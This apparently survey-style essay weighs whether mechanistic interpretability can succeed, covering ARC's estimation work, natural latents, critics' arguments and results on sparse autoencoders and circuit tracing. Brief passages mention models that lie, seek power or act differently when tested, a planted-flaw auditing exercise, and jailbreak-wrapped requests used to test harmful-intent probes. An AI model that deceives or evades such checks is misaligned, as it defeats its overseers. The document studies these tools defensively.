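The rule makes sense for a model that behaves well in every test, because a thousand good answers from it are poor evidence about the next one. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in a sample, and eventually to train models to reduce that estimate.

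In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC adopted a more concrete target. ARC conjectures that, for the same amount of computing, a mechanistic method with suitable advice can always estimate at least as accurately as random sampling. The summary of a talk on *Low probability estimation* suggests that this target could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. But a method could meet that definition even if nobody could follow how it reached its estimates. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

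The approach works best on untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it. The method approximates the distribution of activations in each layer with a bell curve, adds the most important corrections and works out how the next layer will transform that distribution. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed to reach the same accuracy. It could also estimate the probability of some events about 100 times too rare for sampling to detect.

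Training creates structure that these corrections miss. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC for better estimates on random networks, calls estimation for trained networks "remarkably hard" and notes that ARC's methods already break down on deeper random networks.

There may also be networks that nobody can analyse from their weights alone. Most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If training could produce weights like that, examining the finished network would not explain how it works. ARC's answer is to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. In June 2026, though, one of its researchers wrote that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate. He said it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing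 to find one.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, treats its programme as two bets. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls the first very likely: that every behaviour of a neural network has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour by training. He puts ARC's overall chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually quick for a theoretical programme.

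### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC has published some of its hardest test cases. *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks. The best-studied read a list of numbers in order and give the position of the second-largest.

ARC decides whether it fully understands one of these networks by counting bits of surprise. The total is one bit for each yes-or-no fact that an explanation has to check in the weights, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy afterwards. ARC claims full understanding if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training did to find the network.

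The smallest network they describe handles lists of two numbers with 10 parameters and makes about one mistake in 13,000. Its output is made up of six linear pieces. The explanation checks 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, and 4 more about which of two coefficients is larger in four of the pieces. In the other two pieces, the two coefficients have to be equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which costs 11 bits each time. The total is

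14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits

and almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks training plausibly did about that much selection. The explanation also predicts the error rate with a handful of calculations, where sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

Checking the pieces one by one won't work for much deeper networks, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the checking for the next network, which has 32 parameters, and thinks it "more-or-less" has a full understanding. It has so far failed to understand a network with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

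Some of its 16 hidden neurons have known roles. One roughly stores the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. After the numbers 1, 3, 2, 5, they would hold 3 and 2. A third stores how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Two more make the same comparison but leave one particular recent entry out of the maximum. Leaving out entries is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, because the maximum falls only when the largest number is left out. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

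That would count as a success in many interpretability papers, but it doesn't meet ARC's standard, because most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the small errors in the descriptions add up. ARC can't turn what it knows into an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and it has challenged others to do so. Volunteers have since described more of the neurons. One volunteer found a simple formula that accounts for about 99% of the variation in the input to four neurons, but the formula was fitted to observed activations, not deduced from the weights.

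The standard is arguably too demanding for some purposes. Biologists understand a great deal about hearts without being able to calculate a patient's pulse from anatomy, and someone who wants to find and remove one behaviour may not need to understand the other 11 neurons. But anyone who claims to know everything a large model might do should first be able to meet the standard for a model with 432 parameters, and language models can easily do the tasks in this collection.

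### Should concepts come first?

All of these standards take some units for granted, whether steps, variables or pieces of a network. People who put concepts first think the choice of units is the main problem. *What is a circuit?* raises their concerns about whether a network can be divided into distinct circuits, whether that depends on how it was trained, and whether defining a feature differently gives different circuits. If it does, a longer catalogue of circuits won't help, because its entries depend on a choice that nobody has justified. The XOR network with 85 perfect circuits shows that these concerns have some basis.

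John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, studies what makes something a good concept. He expects many different learning systems to arrive at roughly the same concepts, because some summaries of the world are useful almost everywhere. He and David Lorell have proposed a mathematical definition of such a summary, which they call a natural latent.

A variable L is a natural latent for two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, if you can work out L from either set alone and if, once you know L, neither set gives you any more information about the other. For example, if you flip a bent coin 2,000 times and split the flips into two batches, you can estimate the coin's bias well from either batch. If you already know the bias, the results of one batch don't help you predict the other. The bias is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately.

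Natural latents are attractive because any two for the same observations must carry the same information. Suppose M is a natural latent as well as L. You can compute M from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results must match. Given L, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the results are certain to match only if L determines M. The same argument with L and M swapped shows that M determines L.

Interpretability researchers badly want a uniqueness result like this, and none of the other approaches has given them one. But the result has two large gaps. Many sets of observations have no natural latent. And because the theorem is about observations, it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will use the natural latent or show where in the activations to find it. Researchers have to test real networks to find out, which is Nanda's point about theory.

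Working on paper saves ARC time because it can discard many alignment methods without building them. It rejects a method as soon as its researchers can tell a plausible story about how it would eventually fail. ARC acknowledges that it may therefore miss methods that rely on structure found only in realistic models. A network's structure can be hard to predict, and the experimenters who analysed the modular addition network had not expected it to use angles.

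### What theory and experiment have given each other

Experiments have shaped most of these theories. Early versions of causal abstraction assigned separate neurons to each step of an algorithm. This looked too strict because neurons can be polysemantic, so later versions allowed rotations. Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered a network with ordinary methods before they could write a short proof about it. ARC says it found the details that make its estimates accurate only after it began comparing its methods with random sampling.

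Theory has changed experiments less often. The clearest case is causal abstraction, which gave experimenters a precise way to say what a swap should do. They used it for years before anyone proved that it is trivial unless the map is restricted. The proof gives them good reason to state which maps they allowed, to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights and to test on new names. Compact proofs and mechanistic estimates have so far been of little use to people who study large language models. Christiano's example is that nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve a simple kind of maths problem, although anyone can measure this by running it.

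## Is it reasonable to bet that networks can be understood?

No theory can yet show whether people will ever be able to follow a large model's computation, so researchers who try are making a bet. The bet can succeed only if networks contain structure that humans can follow, and if researchers find enough of it before the systems they worry about are in use. The findings must also make a difference, for example by leading a company to hold back a dangerous model.

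Neel Nanda told The Inside View in 2023 that the existence of such structure was a "bold hypothesis", because the accepted wisdom in machine learning was that networks are inscrutable. He expects training to produce whatever algorithms suit a network's layers of linear algebra, and he thinks those algorithms will tend to make sense to humans, though he doesn't expect the networks to be easy to read. The modular addition network fits this view, since anyone who remembers school trigonometry can follow its algorithm.

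He bet on the hypothesis because people had put so little work into understanding networks. He estimated that the field had 30 to 50 people, and said it would be "so embarrassing" if AI killed everyone when researchers could have interpreted it but hadn't worked hard enough. Embarrassment can't be the whole argument, because it would justify every neglected idea equally. But the field's small size is a good reason to try, because one more person in a field of 40 can change what it finds out.

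Chris Olah had made a similar case two years earlier, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what neural networks do, biologists would fight each other for the right to study it. He also had evidence that there was something to find, because the same features and circuits kept forming in image networks with different designs and training data. That would be odd if each network's internal structure were arbitrary.

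### From 50,000 parameters to hundreds of billions

Olah said in that interview that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. But he gave several reasons for optimism. Large models might be easier to understand in some ways. Repeated patterns also save work, since a researcher who understands a detector for curves at one angle mostly understands the detectors for other angles. If the stakes were high enough, society might pay for an enormous amount of human labour. And circuits might form larger structures, as cells form tissues, so that researchers could answer some safety questions without examining every circuit.

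In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Paul Christiano argued that people were worrying about scale too early, because researchers almost never had a good understanding of anything in a network, however small, and so had no good methods to scale up yet. He thought that once people could do the job well, they could very probably automate the literal steps they took, and do so efficiently enough for the largest models. He said he would change his mind if people came to understand many small circuits but no general lessons emerged and the work got no easier.

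Christiano cautioned that the best example proved little. When researchers switched off the curve detectors in an image network, its accuracy fell by 3.3%, and a handwritten replacement recovered half of the loss. He pointed out that a crude substitute might recover as much, since switching neurons off can harm a network far more than losing their information would. He expected many neurons to be messy and to represent unfamiliar concepts, of which a person could grasp only one aspect at a time. The goal could then be an algorithm that people fully understand and that performs as well as the network, even if no single neuron has a simple explanation.

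ARC's later trouble with a network of 432 parameters supports his view of where the bottleneck is. It also makes the bet look worse, because researchers are still stuck on the part he wanted them to finish before they worried about scale.

### Could some concepts be beyond us?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to state exactly what a believer in interpretability has to believe. They compare the concepts a model uses with those a person understands. The problem would be what they call alien concepts, which matter to the model's behaviour but which no explanation could convey to a human. A concept that only the model has isn't necessarily alien, because the person may be able to learn it.

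Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism has a strong version, that humans can understand everything important for an AI's behaviour given enough time and good tools, and a weak version, that they can understand most of it. Both versions apply to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They offer no argument that either version is true, but they say that a convincing case against even the weak one should make researchers consider working on something else.

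The principle comes from an analogy with computers, which the physicist David Deutsch has developed. Any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, so perhaps any mind of a certain kind can understand any other. But being able to run a program doesn't mean understanding it. A person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and understand it no better at the end. The weak version also has a practical problem, since researchers might understand most of a model's behaviour and still miss the part that makes it dangerous.

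### Amodei's timetable

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. He compares the goal to an MRI scan of a model, one highly likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses that let users get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

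He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expects the MRI between 2030 and 2035, so if AI develops as fast as he fears, the MRI will come at least three years after the AI it is meant to examine. Amodei knows this and describes a race between interpretability and AI development. He wants more researchers, as well as export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability. If AI arrives by 2027, even two extra years would end before 2030.

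He answers that the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem. He also acknowledges that knowing every concept and circuit in a model wouldn't be enough to know how to reduce the risks. To address that gap, Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. The exercise was useful, though the teams knew there was something to find.

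### When low odds are good enough

A bet can be sound even if it will probably fail. Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success and works on them anyway. To judge such a bet, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and compare the total with what the same people and money could achieve elsewhere.

Olah's interview with 80,000 Hours includes a ladder of outcomes, from complete understanding down to catching the occasional problem. The outcomes in this table follow his, but the numbers are invented for illustration:

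| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People understand everything in a powerful model | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| They understand one slice, such as whether it is manipulating someone | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| They catch some problems, some of the time | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Nothing useful | 48% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 10, and only 2 of that comes from complete understanding. Someone certain that nobody will ever fully understand a large model would put the total at 8, which could still beat the alternatives. But if the same resources would produce 12 elsewhere, the bet is poor even for an optimist.

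A single researcher or funder has to ask, more narrowly, how much one more person would improve the odds. That improvement usually shrinks as a field grows, because newcomers take up less promising projects or duplicate each other's work. Nanda's argument from neglect was therefore stronger in 2023, going by his own count of the field, than it would be for a field of thousands.

### What a poor record should do to the odds

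Suppose, with invented numbers again, that you start with a 30% belief that the field is tractable, meaning that researchers can understand networks well enough and soon enough to be useful. You then see several years of weak results. You think such results had a 50% chance of happening if the field is tractable and a 95% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

P(tractable given weak results) = (0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.15 / 0.815 ≈ 0.18

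So your estimate of the chance of success should fall from 30% to about 18%. If success would be worth 100 and failure nothing, the expected value falls from 30 to 18. The work is still worth doing if the best alternative is worth 10. If the alternative is worth 20, interpretability was the better choice before the weak results, but the alternative is better now.

The answer depends heavily on the 50%, the chance of weak results even if the field is on the right track. If you raise it to 90% because the field is young and tiny, your belief falls only to 29%. If you lower it to 20% because you think a tractable field would have had something to show by now, your belief falls to 8%. Nanda's remark about how little people had tried is a claim about this probability.

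Hendrycks and Hiscott, whose AI Frontiers essay calls for putting fewer resources into interpretability, argue the opposite. They say that companies and institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into it for more than a decade, with "roughly nonexistent" returns. Each failure they list should count only to the extent that it is new evidence. A second, independent run of weak results would lower the 18% to about 11%, but a second failure with the same cause as the first should hardly change it. The failure of saliency maps is weak evidence about circuits, which researchers study with different methods.

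People who watched the same progress disagree about whether it was good. In the comments on *Cars and Elephants* (2022), by the AI researcher David Krueger, Lawrence Chan said networks had proved surprisingly interpretable. Three years earlier, he said, many people would have denied that anyone would ever find a non-trivial circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 125 million parameters, and a team had since found one. Oliver Habryka replied that he had hoped for far more when he saw Olah's work six years before. He thought understanding had barely kept up with changes in how people build networks, and he asked whether anyone could find predictions of slower progress. Without predictions from the time, people on each side can choose estimates of how likely this progress was that suit their view.

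### Can a short account describe a terabyte of weights?

Some critics think understanding a large network is impossible, others that it will take too long, and others that it isn't worth the resources. These claims need different evidence. Someone could prove that complete understanding is impossible without showing that partial understanding is useless, and a method that works perfectly in 2040 may come too late to help with a model released in 2027.

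Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to saying that neural networks can't be understood. They describe AI models as complex systems, with huge numbers of parts that interact weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space instead of the one next to it.

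They then point out that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. If a kilobyte were enough to capture what the model does, they argue, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2018 when he said that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, someone would have solved the problem long before.

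*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) turns this into a theorem. It proves that four things can't all be true: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, the explanation of it is completely faithful, and the explanation is short. The measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the input. You can see roughly why the theorem holds from

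complexity of the answer ≤ length of the explanation + the AI's remaining error + a constant

where all the lengths are in bits. A completely faithful explanation lets you reconstruct what the AI would predict, and a few more bits correct its mistakes, so the two together describe the answer. If the answer is complex and the AI makes few mistakes, the explanation has to be long. Making it long but regular doesn't help, because a shorter program could generate anything regular.

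This is less alarming than it sounds. If an answer takes 1,000 bits to describe and the AI's error accounts for 100 of them, the explanation needs about 900 bits, or roughly 110 characters of plain text. For a single input, the minimum length can't be much more than the length of the answer. An explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the longest of these minimums, but the theorem doesn't require it to be terabytes long. A kilobyte is also a strange limit to set. A biology textbook contains about a megabyte of text, and people can understand a cell without keeping all of it in mind.

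Complete faithfulness is the easiest condition to give up. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines an explanation as a function that approximates the AI's behaviour and is simple enough for people to interpret, with a limit k on its complexity. A larger k allows a closer match. We then need to know how large the errors are, and where they occur, when the explanation is simple enough for people to understand.

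Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that simplifying a model means dropping its edge cases, and the risks are often in those cases. If a model takes a million actions a day, an account that correctly predicts 99.9% of them still gets 1,000 wrong. These errors may be harmless if they are scattered at random, but not if they cluster in the rare situations where the model could do serious damage.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on using models' internals at Redwood Research, gave the usual reply in his comments on Krueger's post, which is that you don't need to know how a model chooses between "is" and "was" to get some signal about whether it is lying. Krueger thought you probably do. Chan suggested that the aim should be to set bounds on what the model will do, and Scott Emmons asked how anyone could guarantee a bound while part of the model remained unexplained. Emmons is right about guarantees, but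 a partial explanation can still reveal a problem, and the simplest benefit Christiano hoped for was a clearer warning.

Another reply is that a network may separate into levels. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob compares this to how engineers check a bridge. They model it as rods and joints and ignore the vibrations of individual crystals, which affect the bridge only through things they can measure, such as heat and strain. If networks separate in the same way, deception would be a high-level behaviour. Only a few behaviours at that level might be active at each token, and checking them all could take little compute. Vaintrob calls this a "plausible myth" and doesn't give any of his scenarios better than even odds. That is enough to rebut the claim that interpretability fails in nearly every plausible future, but it doesn't give researchers a plan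 for making interpretability work.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to study higher levels. They recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and skips the circuits underneath. They support this by noting that removing entire layers often leaves a model's behaviour much the same. They report using the approach to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. But it relies on some of those patterns matching concepts that people recognise, such as honesty. They object to the step-by-step account of the mechanism but accept a good part of what Nanda called the bold hypothesis.

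### Predicting a system without running it

An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. Other systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the quickest way to learn what they will do is to run them. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that ecosystems and brains are like this, and that advanced AI systems acting in a complicated world probably will be too. It cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate the brain from individual neurons upwards and, according to the essay, wasted $1.6 billion.

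Stephen Wolfram, in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), also connects machine learning with irreducibility. In its summary of the book edition (2025), Wolfram Media warns that some successes of AI may "resist explanation" and that the field may never have a simple unifying theory. If so, people waiting for one could wait forever. Experimenters would lose less, since researchers found induction heads without a unifying theory.

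Irreducibility rules out fewer predictions than it seems to. For example, suppose a program starts at zero and adds either 2 or 4 at each step, according to a very complicated rule. You may have to run a million steps to find out the total, but you can see immediately that it will be even.

In a reply to the essay, Erik Jenner gave a more realistic example. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess system far stronger than any human, without running it. But someone who knew that it searches for moves that lead to winning positions could predict that it will win. Safety researchers mostly want these coarser predictions, such as whether a model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a test. The essayist agreed that such predictions are possible, but thought researchers would have to be extremely lucky to find the relevant facts quickly. Nobody has shown that deception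 is as easy to see in a network as evenness is in the program.

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience, added that researchers may not need to understand most of the model. If an AI has separate parts for planning and for judging outcomes, they can study those and ignore how it represents chairs. He would ultimately like a statistical theory of how networks learn representations, similar to the physics of gases, and sees interpretability experiments as evidence for building one. He called the field "a reasonably high EV bet", where EV means expected value.

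### The car and the elephant

Krueger objects that even if interpretability is possible, another approach may be better. Suppose you want a safe vehicle, and you have a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. You could repair the car or tinker with the elephant until it is safe and predictable. He compares reverse-engineering a network to working on the elephant, and designing AI from modular parts that people already understand to working on the car.

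The analogy leads to a dilemma. If simple principles underlie intelligent behaviour, engineers should build systems from those principles directly. If no such principles exist, interpretability researchers won't find any in a network. Krueger called the argument hand-wavy and said he wrote it in about an hour, but the replies show that it is hard to dismiss.

John Wentworth argued that nobody has a car. He compared hand-designed AI to the car in *The Flintstones*, which moves only because its passengers run. He thought people should study the elephant, the trained network, to learn the mechanics needed to build an engine. Krueger answered that this makes interpretability harder, because its tools would have to reveal unknown principles as well as detect bad behaviour.

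Nanda replied that recognising parts is easier than assembling them. Researchers might be able to trace a behaviour to several pieces and see how they work together, yet have no idea how to design a system with thousands of such pieces. Krueger granted that this could be true, but not that extracting the pieces from a network is easier than building them. He suggested doing some of both. The record at the time supported Krueger. Chan acknowledged that nobody had fully reverse-engineered an algorithm from a large network that wouldn't have been easier to write by hand, but noted that nobody could write a program to do many of the things GPT-3 could do.

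Krueger also argued that understanding the network won't be enough, because an advanced system will use resources outside itself, as people do when they write things down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a version of this argument. They write that mechanistic interpretability explains models rather than the systems that act, and that a group of AI agents may behave in ways nobody could predict from studying one of them, much as a flock of birds does.

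### Will it come too late?

Vaintrob takes this criticism more seriously than any other. He thinks it very likely that extremely strange and powerful AI will arrive before researchers have even messy tools for tracking deception, though he still sees a chance that the tools will be ready in time. He compares the field to physics in the early 20th century, when researchers had many new ways to probe atoms and didn't yet know which results were fundamental, while sceptics compare it to Galileo with his primitive telescope. He also takes seriously the possibility that today's methods for finding features and circuits will prove irrelevant to deception.

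Automation is the main hope for going faster. Christiano suggested that machines could repeat a human researcher's steps. Chan went further and proposed that weaker AIs might understand a powerful one on people's behalf. Emmons objected that humans still wouldn't understand the powerful AI. Nanda thought this disagreement was mostly about wording. He would count it as winning if people partly understood a system and weaker AIs that they trusted understood the rest well enough to make the system safe.

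That would avoid the limits of human memory, and perhaps the problem of alien concepts too. But people would need good reasons to trust the weaker AIs, and explaining how those work is the original problem on a smaller scale. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie calls the idea very speculative and thinks an AI able to do this work could already be dangerous.

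### What else could the researchers be doing?

Segerie thinks other safety work is a better use of people's time than interpretability. He says that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he would expect ordinary prompting to have helped more than examining the model's internals. He would rather people monitored the reasoning that models write in English, attacked models to find their weaknesses, tested them for dangerous abilities and worked on regulation.

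He is especially doubtful about listing a model's features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a dangerous object. Even a complete explanation wouldn't make a system safe. Physicists understand nuclear weapons very well, but the weapons are still a threat.

Segerie also thought interpretability was taking too many newcomers. At the end of one AI safety training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as hackathons on other topics. Someone can think the field is worthwhile and still agree that additional researchers should work on something else.

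Segerie writes that perhaps his main problem with interpretability is that it reinforces the idea that people must build powerful, dangerous AIs and then align them. He would rather they built only AIs that are safe by design. He also worries that researchers will think they understand more than they do, and that what they learn will help developers build more powerful models. In the table of invented outcomes, harms like these would give "nothing useful", which has a 48% chance, a negative value. If that value were −5, the total would drop from 10 to 7.6, and an alternative worth 8 would become the better choice.

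Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety and governance, strongly disagreed in the comments. He argued that people achieve safety by design through understanding what goes on inside networks. He also argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before people knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Segerie replied that this reasoning could defend any research at all. Ngo then proposed judging how promising research is by whether it tackles deep problems with fascinating phenomena and gives researchers rapid feedback from reality. Nanda uses much the same test. Ngo's argument addresses the objection that interpretability has no clear use yet, but not the objection that it will be too slow, because Galileo's astronomy didn't have to produce results by a deadline.

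Ngo also pointed out that Segerie had listed alternatives without showing that they were valuable. Segerie admitted that he hadn't yet made the positive case for governance work. An argument from opportunity cost needs an estimate of each option's value, and neither man gave one. Both agreed that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability.

Another commenter wanted people to work directly on a theory of deep learning, and gave the example of the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation to how very wide networks learn. If it explained 80% of a model's behaviour, interpretability researchers could investigate the other 20% and use the theory to judge which findings were surprising. Ngo thought much of the explanation must lie in the real world, and doubted that this kind of mathematics would connect networks to it. Nobody in the exchange suggested stopping experiments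 in the meantime.

Some people would still rather wait while others improve the models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, allows that caution about investing too much may be reasonable, but says that if he held that view, he would hope someone else was willing to take the opposite one.

Segerie wants a "non-zero amount" of interpretability research, and Krueger thinks it makes sense as part of a portfolio. Even Hendrycks and Hiscott don't ask researchers to stop. They want the field's funding to follow its track record, and they want anyone planning for AI safety to assume that interpretability won't work. Someone who puts the odds of success at 18% can plan on that assumption and still fund some of the research.

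## What did sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing deliver?

Anyone who wants funding to follow the field's track record needs to look closely at 2023 to 2025, when researchers put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders and then into tracing circuits made of similar features. They hoped to improve on work like a 2023 DeepMind study, in which the team worked out part of a circuit in a large model mostly by hand.

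### Finding the right letter in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, asked whether methods developed on small models would work on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They used multiple-choice questions, which require a model to know the answer and give its letter. Chinchilla gave the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. They studied only how the model gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the facts.

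Every attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total, so the researchers could measure how much each one directly raised the right letter's score. Out of about 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. The researchers took the activations of those 45 from one question and inserted them into a run on another question with a different correct letter. The model then usually gave the first question's correct letter. The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it.

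These heads compare numbers to recognise the correct letter. The team found that they could compress those numbers into three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode position in a list, so that B counts as "second item". To test this, they changed the format. New punctuation between the options made no real difference, but when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though the model itself also did badly on those questions.

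AI Frontiers counts this against the field. The explanation was only partial, but the researchers found its limits themselves, by testing it on formats they hadn't used to develop it. The study is encouraging for partial understanding, since the standard tools worked on a model hundreds of times larger than most studied before. But Lieberum and colleagues called the work "very labor intensive", and it covered only the last steps of one narrow skill, which is discouraging for anyone who wants complete understanding. When they wrote those steps as pseudocode, names like "item number" were right only to a first approximation. They suspected that a more detailed account would have to stick with the linear algebra.

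### Can a sparse autoencoder recognise a harmful request?

Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would save much of this labour, because they could train a dictionary of features once and then look up what a model was representing. But nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the dictionary against. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if the method was on the right track, it should already help with some task that people care about for other reasons.

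They chose to detect whether a user is asking for help with something harmful, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. To make this harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also wrote innocent messages that looked harmful, such as ones that only asked how many words a harmful request contained. They trained the detectors on some of these disguises and tested them on others.

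An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, but a sparse probe takes a weighted sum of only k of the autoencoder's coefficients:

score = v₁f₁(x) + v₂f₂(x) + … + vₖfₖ(x) + b

Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of message because it can use more information. They thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar kinds, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

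The linear probe did best on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of messages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful message scores higher than every harmless one, it got 1.0 on the familiar kind and 0.999 on the unfamiliar. Sparse probes with a single feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, they fit it and did well on new messages of a familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

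The autoencoder lost some of the information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by about 0.001 on the training data, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar messages. Checking the autoencoder only on familiar data would have missed this problem.

The team couldn't say why the autoencoder had failed. It might have missed the concept of harmful intent, or the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not have found one. They were unsure whether a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the linear probe. With a theory of how models represent concepts, they would have known what to expect before running the experiment.

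Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made a related objection in the comments. He thought that even if autoencoders split activations perfectly into understandable features, sparse probes might not generalise any better, so the experiment doesn't test whether autoencoders do this. He thought the experiment showed a more general limit of interpretability, because just classifying messages with a linear probe doesn't require understanding anything. A DeepMind researcher replied that if people justify autoencoders by their usefulness, failing at a useful task counts against them. He would have been happy if autoencoders had come a close second, but the gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concepts.

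Autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless messages responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed the data, which presumably improved the linear probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for flaws of this kind. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

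Smith and colleagues cut back their work on sparse autoencoders. They considered their own result too weak to justify a change of direction by itself, but taking other teams' failures into account, they concluded that the method was unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had probably over-invested in it. They did not think everyone should stop working on autoencoders, which they still expected to help people explore puzzling behaviour in models.

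The evidence is strongest against the hope that a dictionary would list everything a model represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* adds a test on artificial data with known features, in which three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Marks noted that many people had wanted such a list so they could check it for dangerous features, and he agreed that they should now be much less optimistic. He had never relied on getting a complete list himself, and he thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions should be useful already.

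### How to build an attribution graph

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Also in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described Anthropic's method for connecting features into a diagram called an attribution graph. It works on one prompt at a time:

1. Researchers train a stand-in for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it reads, but a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it can replace the calculation. Each of its features reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
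2. They run the model on the prompt and note where the stand-in gets an MLP's output wrong. They add each discrepancy back in as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, meaning how strongly each position attends to each earlier one, at the values the model used.
3. They calculate how much each active feature pushes on every later one.
4. They remove the parts that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%.
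5. They group features with similar meanings by hand and test the resulting story on the original model.

The calculation in step 3 is simple because, once the attention patterns are fixed, the direct effects between features are linear. If a is a feature's activation and w is the weight connecting it to a later feature, then

contribution = a × w

and the total input to the later feature is the sum of all the contributions it receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin". It contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and nothing else does, the total is 3.2, and Texas is responsible for most of it.

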